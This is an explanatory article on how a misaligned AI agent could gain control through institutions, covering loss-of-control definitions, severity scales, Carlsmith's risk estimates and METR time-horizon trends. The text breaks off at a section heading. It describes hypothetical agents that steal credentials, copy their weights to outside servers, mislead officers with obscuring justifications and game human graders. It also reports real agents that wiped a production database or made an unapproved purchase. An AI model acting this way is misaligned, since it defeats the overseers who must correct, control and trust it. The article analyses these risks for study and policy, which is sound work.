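# How a misaligned AI agent could gain control through institutions, the economy and military systems

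## What do these scenarios describe?

Researchers and regulators use the term "loss of control" for situations in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control of it. The concern is about as old as computing, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The report also finds that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

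The scenarios differ a great deal in speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from an AI system that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to a gradual loss of human influence. An agent that gains control through companies, government departments or armed forces could fall almost anywhere in that range. According to Bengio and colleagues, every such case requires a system able to undermine human control, a tendency in that system to use this ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

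### Agents, aims and access

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the next message. Agents are usually built around a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text. To turn the model into an agent, engineers add software that splits a goal into sub-tasks and runs them in sequence, a memory that lasts beyond a single session, and connections to other systems, such as a web browser or a company's payment account. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, which rises, for example, with the complexity of the goals and with how much the system does without human intervention.

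An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend. Misalignment requires neither consciousness nor malice. "Aims" is shorthand for a stable pattern in the system's behavior, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that such language can easily suggest more than the evidence supports.

Misalignment can arise because developers don't write out an agent's aims line by line. They reward certain behaviour in training, and the reward may not accurately reflect what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. An agent may also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin,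 the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Collecting the coin and going to that spot had involved identical behaviour during training, so the researchers couldn't have told which goal the agent had learned by watching it there. An agent in a bank or a ministry could likewise pass its tests with the wrong goal if that goal produced the same behaviour as the intended one during testing.

A misaligned agent can do little harm without access to things it can act on. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, divides this access into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an agent's environment offers, such as a payment account or a network connection. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, a firm can connect an agent to its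 bank account but still require a person to approve each payment.

None of this depends on how clever the agent is. The same model has few opportunities as a customer service chatbot and many more when it administers cloud servers, where it might create new computing resources or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. People also decide what access an agent has, and they can change it. Stix and colleagues base their proposals on access because researchers do not agree on which abilities would be enough for loss of control, or at what level, whereas an operator can list an agent's permissions today.

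Agents can still exceed the limits they are given, though. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could shop online, once made a purchase without asking a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions, but evidently nothing in the payment process enforced this. Stix and colleagues also expect that more advanced agents could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them wider access, so an agent's initial permissions may not show how much access it will eventually have.

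### Can people get control back?

The two most influential definitions treat recovery differently. Bengio and colleagues include the difficulty of recovery in theirs: one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues, working from that edition, could not tell whether the phrase covered cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording explicitly includes those cases.

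Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can voluntarily use the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code defines loss of control as the risk that people will lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Elsewhere, the code lists irreversibility, along with speed and reach, among six characteristics that contribute to systemic risks in general, but it doesn't include irreversibility among the essential characteristics, so a risk can qualify as systemic without it.

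Taken literally, the Code covers events that the *International AI Safety Report* leaves out. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Nobody was reliably directing the agent, but regaining control of it was simple. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. That reading seems right, but a large failure that engineers reversed in a week at modest cost would still fit the Code's definition and not the report's.

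Each definition suits its purpose. A regulator needs companies to assess the danger early, and nobody knows during an incident whether control will return. A scientific survey of extreme outcomes must distinguish them from ordinary malfunctions. The stricter definition is more useful for scenarios about institutions, because their outcome depends largely on whether people could remove an agent once an organisation relied on it.

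In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object to this way of framing the problem. They argue that writers on loss of control rarely establish what control is, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, control belongs to someone (a person, a company, humanity) at some level, and it depends on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening in which people and machines both take part. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges lose some of their ability to establish facts. People might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

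This is too wide to serve as a replacement definition. Chin and colleagues themselves say that the potential for loss of control, in their sense, has long existed, and a term that covers both an overwhelmed court and an AI takeover does little to distinguish them. But their correction about where to look for loss of control is hard to dismiss. Bollinger and colleagues likewise treat it as a property of the system in which a model operates and not of the model alone. Even the EU's drafters partly share this view. They list tools, computing power and the level of human oversight as sources of risk separate from a model's capabilities. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, limits the rules to models but has companies also consider the surrounding software.

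Chin and colleagues also point to a gap in the usual argument. Authors often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing the ability to shape the world, but don't show how. Scenarios in which an AI gains control through institutions are, in effect, attempts to fill that gap.

### How bad, and how hard to stop

Stix and colleagues wanted to describe degrees of loss of control as well as define which events count. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They placed those 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion.

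The mildest degree is deviation, which causes some harm but is easy to contain. The wiped database is an example, though Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control proper. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. Stix and colleagues give the example of "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure and drastically slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The standard example is human extinction.

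The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at $1.4 billion, a threshold that Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level emergencies and adjusted for inflation. To compare such different sums they used a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded and four end in extinction. Extinction is priced at $550 trillion and scores 100. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

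The figures are less reliable than they look. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. As a result, their graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to price. That is a serious omission for takeover through institutions, since people might live on, fed and unharmed, with no way to remove the systems that hold decisive power over them. Persistence would be close to the maximum, but it is not obvious what dollar figure to put on the severity. The three degrees are therefore less useful for classifying a permanent loss that leaves everyone alive than for distinguishing an accident from a disaster.

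### Undermining oversight, or outlasting it

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system works against oversight by hiding what it is doing, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control themselves, which can happen without the system resisting anyone. The broadest version of passive loss of control is gradual disempowerment, the slow erosion of human influence across a whole society.

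There is some evidence for the habit behind passive loss. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, people checking an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct errors when the correction took extra effort. The task was annotation, which is very different from running a ministry. But Bollinger and colleagues' interviews with 14 practitioners and researchers suggest a similar pattern. As agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

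In practice, active and passive loss of control are likely to mix. An agent needs far less skill to get past a supervisor who has stopped reading the logs than to deceive an attentive one, so passive loss of control makes active loss of control possible with less capable agents.

### The agent that escapes and the agent that people invite in

Bollinger and colleagues, who study how outsiders might detect these events, describe two threat models. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money and other resources, which help with almost any goal. In their illustration, an agent inside an AI company is due for an evaluation that may lead the company to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks, it submits legitimate-looking requests for more computing power and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside servers. By the time researchers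 notice and try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The agent pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency, which it first earned by reporting software flaws for rewards.

In institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent access to powerful systems for economic or political reasons, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access. The agent does not need to escape. It may simply be succeeding at its task by a measure that does not match what the organisation needs. Bollinger and colleagues see a small version of this in a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services, when a coding agent with a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt the live environment. A 13-hour outage followed.

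The difference matters for anyone trying to stop such an agent. An escaped agent has to find servers and money, which in principle leaves traces, whereas a compromised institution has no break-in to investigate. The agent's actions are all authorised, the institution is both victim and operator, and deciding whether the agent has gone wrong requires a judgement about what the institution wanted. Bollinger and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that AI systems already had every ability that institutional compromise required. No system had yet fully demonstrated what the escape scenario required, though they found that the gap was narrowing fast. Institutional compromise can also turn into the escape scenario, when an agent with legitimate access starts to acquire resources that nobody authorised.

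Both differ from a seizure of power by people using obedient AI, where the threat comes from the users.

### One scenario from start to finish

In Bollinger and colleagues' example of institutional compromise, a ministry of defence buys an agent to manage logistics and connects it to inventory databases, procurement systems, transport networks and budget tools. Because economic and geopolitical pressure is strong, the ministry deploys the agent quickly, after only limited red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). The agent's measure of success is efficiency, which it pursues hard.

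The agent soon begins rerouting supplies based on its own threat assessments and making purchases that depart from what commanders intended. When officers ask about this, it gives justifications that satisfy them and obscure how much it now decides by itself. Over six months, the agent's choices reshape the supply chain until overriding them would disrupt operations. Nothing that happens on any single day would make someone raise an alarm. Then fighting starts and a real disruption hits the supply lines. Forward positions run short because of the earlier rerouting, and the ministry cannot end its dependence on the agent in time to help the force it has deployed.

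So far this is at worst a bounded loss of control. The ministry can still switch the agent off and rebuild, though slowly and at a terrible moment. But suppose the agent had also used its purchasing authority during those six months to rent servers outside the ministry and copy itself onto them. If officers then shut down the ministry's own system, orders would keep going out, and suppliers could not easily tell which ones came from the ministry.

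## How does the argument run, and where can it be challenged?

The case that a misaligned agent could take control through institutions rests on five claims, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. Companies build agents that plan over many steps, outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, and model the world well enough to represent what power would make possible.
2. These agents are so useful that organisations have strong incentives to deploy them widely.
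3. Some of them are misaligned in ways that favour power-seeking, the pursuit of resources, influence or protection from correction.
4. The misaligned agents get enough access to companies, infrastructure, government or armed forces to gain lasting influence.
5. People fail to correct them while they still can.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the best-known version of the argument while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises. The first three cover capability, incentives and the difficulty of alignment. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will scale until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of civilisation's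 potential. The fifth premise includes access only implicitly. In scenarios about institutions, access deserves its own premise, because firms and ministries largely decide how much of it AI systems get.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds situational awareness as another precondition, meaning that the system can tell that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Without this awareness, an agent would have no basis for behaving well in tests and differently afterwards.

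### Why would different goals lead to power?

An agent that manages hospital supplies and an agent that trades bonds have different final goals. Both will usually do better with more money and computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

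*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the step from power being useful for an agent's goals to the agent pursuing it. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others to one of them. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Some pursuit of power would also not be enough for the argument, which needs many agents to pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

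In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they defined the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best plan could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues then shuffled the rewards among the states. In at least half of the shuffles, a state that leaves more options open has more power, and moving towards it is the better choice.

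In a toy case, a patient agent can either shut down for good or settle in one of four other states. If we assign five different rewards at random to these five outcomes, shutdown has a one-in-five chance of getting the highest. Otherwise, the agent's best plan is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured from results like this that patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

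Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorems only cover avoiding shutdown, which is a long way from disempowering humanity. The second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the same theorem most agents would go there and stay. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states is weak evidence about shutdown too. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) cites a similar point from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that most arrangements of car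 parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car to break down.

These objections seem to me to show that the theorems aren't evidence about real agents, or at least that nobody should rely much on the counting. The informal point still holds, since an agent can't do its job once someone has switched it off.

Thorstad also doubts that training will produce misalignment severe enough to matter. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The standard examples of worse errors come mostly from simple game-playing agents, while language models understand what people mean. Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, the model rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak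 evidence, because a model's answer in a chat can differ from what it does when given tools and a task. OpenAI's Operator, for example, made its unapproved purchase despite its training.

Thorstad's standard for dangerous power-seeking fits a single agent that tries to take control of everything. It fits less well when thousands of agents each secure a slightly larger budget, a few more permissions and some protection against replacement. Carlsmith's scaling premise is about power-seeking in aggregate, so the agents' combined gains could disempower people even if no single agent aims at that. Each agent would then be less like a bank robber than like an official who asks for a bigger budget every year, which is much more common behavior.

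### When is a bid for power worthwhile?

Carlsmith later conceded part of the criticism in a February 2025 essay, writing that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague and that some of his own earlier work had done so. The AI's whole set of options has to favour seeking power, which requires more than an incentive to seek it.

Carlsmith sorts the conditions into three groups, two of which cover agency and motivation. The agency conditions are that the system can make plans, that planning drives its behaviour, that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and that it considers plans that involve seizing power. The motivation conditions are that it aims at some outcome in the world and that this aim reaches far enough ahead for power to be useful. Taking over the world wouldn't help an agent that has five minutes to fetch a coffee. Carlsmith expects developers to meet most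 of these conditions on purpose, because a good artificial employee would satisfy them. But he calls the case for sufficiently long-term aims hazier, since many useful tasks are short.

The incentives are harder to predict. They come down to a comparison between the best plan for seizing power and the best plan that leaves people in charge, which one can write roughly as

p × (payout − cost of the path) + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of the best alternative

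where p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success. The cost of the path covers whatever the agent ranks low among the things it would have to do along the way, such as lying.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million and living on the run. Suppose, with invented values, that the money is worth 10 to her, her reluctance to lie and steal subtracts 3, failure is worth −8 and keeping her job is worth 2. Theft is then worth 0.5 × (10 − 3) + 0.5 × (−8) = −0.5, which is less than 2, so she keeps her job. Theft becomes the better option once her chance of success exceeds two in three. At 99% it is worth 6.85, and neither her reluctance nor her fear of prison is enough to stop her.

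Classic accounts of AI takeover are set almost entirely at that 99% end. They assume a system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes, so the risk of failure hardly affects its choice, and if one route violates a prohibition, it can take another. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows how little effort or risk takeover must involve for the reasoning to work. If takeover requires particular steps, such as deceiving people or hacking data centres, then even imprecise training against those steps might be enough to make the system decide against takeover.

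Access to institutions also makes gaining influence easier and failure less damaging for the agent. A procurement agent that steers contracts towards suppliers it can influence may never need to break in anywhere or tell an outright lie, and a failed step looks like an ordinary mistake. Even a fairly risk-averse agent might therefore find a small gain worthwhile, though one good audit could undo years of such gains. To make a large gain, the agent would probably have to do something bolder at some point, and then the full comparison applies.

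Carlsmith calls the wider situation "global vulnerability conditions". Under these conditions, humanity keeps its power only because AI systems don't choose to take it, because people succeed in restricting the systems' options, or both. He thinks these conditions will be much harder to avoid than a single all-powerful system.

### What training rewards, and what numbers could do

Two arguments from 2022 support different links in the chain. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* gives a reason to expect dangerous misalignment. Cotra imagines a company that is racing its competitors and takes only the obvious precautions. It trains one model on a very wide range of computer tasks, and people score the results. Because the scorers make mistakes and have biases, a model that has learned how they score will sometimes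 get more reward for work that looks good than for honest work. When they catch a deception and penalise it, the model may learn to be honest or to avoid getting caught, and the scores look the same either way. Behaving well is the best route to a high score as long as people hold power over the model, but once many copies of it do much of the world's research, seizing control of the scoring could work better.

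Cotra's argument applies "without specific countermeasures", as its title says, and developers now take some. It is therefore best read as a description of what countermeasures have to prevent. It also counters part of Thorstad's case, because a model that understands human values perfectly well could use that understanding to please the people who score it.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) assumed that the AI systems had hostile aims and asked whether they would win. It argued that systems of merely human ability would be enough, because there would be so many of them, whereas earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence with abilities far beyond any human's. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using Cotra's earlier estimates, and assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036, Karnofsky calculated that the computers that trained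 the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

An obvious objection is that people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AI systems would first establish a "headquarters", property where they could operate safely. They might recruit human allies to rent it in the allies' names, or make a company's server farm look busy with the company's work while using it for their own purposes. Until then, most of the systems would behave well, as most of a population does before a revolution. Karnofsky also expects that a balance of power between companies and governments would not help if their AI systems coordinated against people.

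The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Karnofsky openly stipulates this, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that join forces against them. Copies of one model might well share aims, but systems from rival developers might not, and Carlsmith notes that an AI that needs partners with different values can expect a smaller share of the winnings. The size of the AI population also depends on running costs staying low compared with training costs. Still, the argument counters one common reason for dismissing the threat, which is that only a godlike machine could pose one.

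### How Carlsmith got to 5%

Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did. The last column below shows how much the final probability would rise if that premise were certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final answer if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning, strategically aware systems becomes feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
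| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| The problem scales to permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

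Carlsmith put the chance that incentives would not be strong at 20%, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work. He put alignment difficulty at 40% because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and liability and public anger to make companies wary of deploying doubtful systems. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning before any damage above $1 trillion, though he was pessimistic about international coordination. He also saw a very large gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control.

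Since the answer is a product, halving any premise halves it. The two premises at 40%, alignment difficulty and scaling, have the most room to rise, so disagreement about them matters most. Disagreement about feasibility matters less. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so it would be hard to defend 65% and 80% for the top two rows today, but raising both to 100% gives only 9.9%. If alignment difficulty and scaling also rise to 80% each, the answer is about 40%. That is the top of the range Carlsmith found by trying low and high values throughout, which started at about 1%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, which he reported as a reason not to rely on it.

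By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the figure to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's entire future. This claim differs slightly from the earlier one because it has no deadline and does not go through the six premises. His reasoning was also different. He had spent much of the preceding year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and concluded that it amounts to getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. Working through the details left him more pessimistic.

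### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Critics call this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53% from six premises and 35% from ten, whatever the subject. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If companies have already deployed misaligned agents at scale, then testing and regulation have failed, and later failures are more likely than they seem today. Disaster could also happen without one of the premises being true, for example if a company deployed a dangerous system by accident.

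Carlsmith raised all three problems himself. He added a percentage point or two for other routes. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admitted that the match proves little, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Together these give 77%, which still seemed a bit low to him. Both he and Carlsmith used three stages, so the number of stages can't explain the gap between their estimates. Most of it comes from the second and third premises. Putting Soares's number for feasibility alone into Carlsmith's calculation raises the result only to 6%, while his number for alignment difficulty alone raises it to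 12%. His number for whether misaligned systems would in fact disempower humanity has the largest effect, raising the result to 22% on its own. That number rests on his belief that sufficiently good thinking leads quickly to decisive technology, such as nanomachines that spread silently and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that takeover stories are harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. Institutional scenarios are among those harder stories, and much of Soares's 77% therefore doesn't apply to them.

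In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks how catastrophe might come about, whereas Lifland would ask how the world reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice matters because splitting an outcome into stages and multiplying their probabilities lowers the estimate for that outcome, whether it is catastrophe or safety. For example, if safety takes four achievements and each is 80% likely, the chance of getting all four is 41%. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the risk is as low as Carlsmith's 5%, but it doesn't support any particular higher number.

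### Apollo's powder keg

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research make an argument that does not depend on misalignment. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. People could create this state by deploying a system too widely, or the system could create it by getting around its restrictions.

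Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach the vulnerable state because capabilities will keep growing and economic and strategic pressure will keep widening access. From then on, safety requires that no spark ever occurs. A spark is a malfunction, either misalignment or a plain fault, such as the one that made early language models respond with nonsense to the rare string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could guarantee that a system would never have a plain fault during its working life. Stix and colleagues conclude that loss of control is highly likely to come eventually and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", but they do not estimate the probability.

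The step about access is convincing, but the rest of the argument depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster were a constant 1% a year, the total risk would reach 39% after 50 years and 99% after 500. But if it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%. Disaster is nearly inevitable only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too quickly, and Stix and colleagues have not shown that it won't. At one point they use the precautionary principle to assume the unsafe outcome, which may be good policy but is not evidence of how likely that outcome is.

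Stix and colleagues also overstate how easily a vulnerable state would lead to loss of control. They define it as a state in which a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control, but very few malfunctions are of the right kind. A model that outputs nonsense in response to an unusual word, for example, doesn't resist shutdown. Misalignment is a more dangerous trigger because it can direct a system's actions, including against attempts to repair it. They also accept that layers of monitoring and control might contain the danger indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with treating the outcome as a matter of chance.

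In the powder keg argument, loss of control includes the bounded kind, which people can eventually contain. It is easy to believe that at least one such event will happen if agents run power grids and supply chains for decades. Permanent takeover is a far stronger claim, and the powder keg argument does not establish it without the arguments about power-seeking.

### What do experts believe now?

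Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and author of the Alignment Newsletter, is at the low end of those who give numbers. Shah assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises without looking at Carlsmith's answers and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. Shah was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, used a scenario model to estimate a probability of about 6% for existential catastrophe through loss of control, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human intellectual work) arrives by 2070. The entry gives another 6% to other AI catastrophes. Both estimates make their assumptions visible, but the inputs are still matters of judgement.

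More recent warnings give shorter timelines and come from people who have worked on AI systems. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is close to Cotra's mechanism, and such gaming has now been observed. How far it would carry over to an attempt to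 take power is still a matter of judgement.

Thorstad makes a philosophical case and offers no competing probability. He argues that a claim as strong as catastrophic power-seeking needs an equally strong argument, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems provide one. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering people could close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad's examples of well-behaved models are conversations, so evidence from agents carrying out tasks could seriously weaken that part of his case. It would do less to weaken the logical part, because cheating on a test does not show that an agent would sacrifice everything else for power.

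These figures can't sensibly be averaged, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, Christiano's warning is about takeover within three, and Shah's estimate runs to 2070 and includes outcomes in which people survive without power. The sample is also skewed. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he was too.

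## What do trends in planning and agentic capability show?

Carlsmith put a 65% probability on capable planning systems becoming feasible by 2070. Researchers can now measure part of this capability. An agent that spent six months reshaping a ministry's supply chain would have to keep its aim, remember what it had done and recover from its mistakes. Nobody has a direct test of that, so most of the evidence is about how long a task an agent can finish without help, which is a narrower ability.

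### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

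METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h were 27 hours and β were 0.6 (a value chosen only for illustration), the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about eight minutes.

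The hours measure how hard a task is for people, and agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because many workers could split them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes would understand.

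### From 27 hours to a working year

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, the long-run doubling time was about the same, at 196 days.

Recent models have improved faster than that. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) had called this guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to distinguish the strongest models from one another. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were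 unreliable with those tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore used new and harder tasks. In November 2026 they reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers. On the old trend, the one-hour level of March 2025 would have risen to only about seven hours by then. Cotra's January guess looks close after all, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

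If the trend continues, the wait for any longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ 27 hours).

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | about 9 months (late summer 2027) | about 18 months (mid-2028) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | about 22 months (autumn 2028) | about 43 months (mid-2030) |

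The doubling time affects the projected dates more than the starting point does. If the true horizon today were half as long, every date would be one doubling time later, which is less than four months at the new rate.

Several things could break the trend. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results during training. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the three measures on which AI progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit this kind of training because software can check answers automatically. Feedback on a task that takes a year comes much more slowly. Companies also can't keep raising the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, and governments or the companies themselves might decide to slow down.

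Growth could also speed up, because each doubling may take less time than the last if AI accelerates AI research. In a January note, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon. But there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up, and forecasts that assume it will are very sensitive to the shape of the curve.

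### How much weight can the hours bear?

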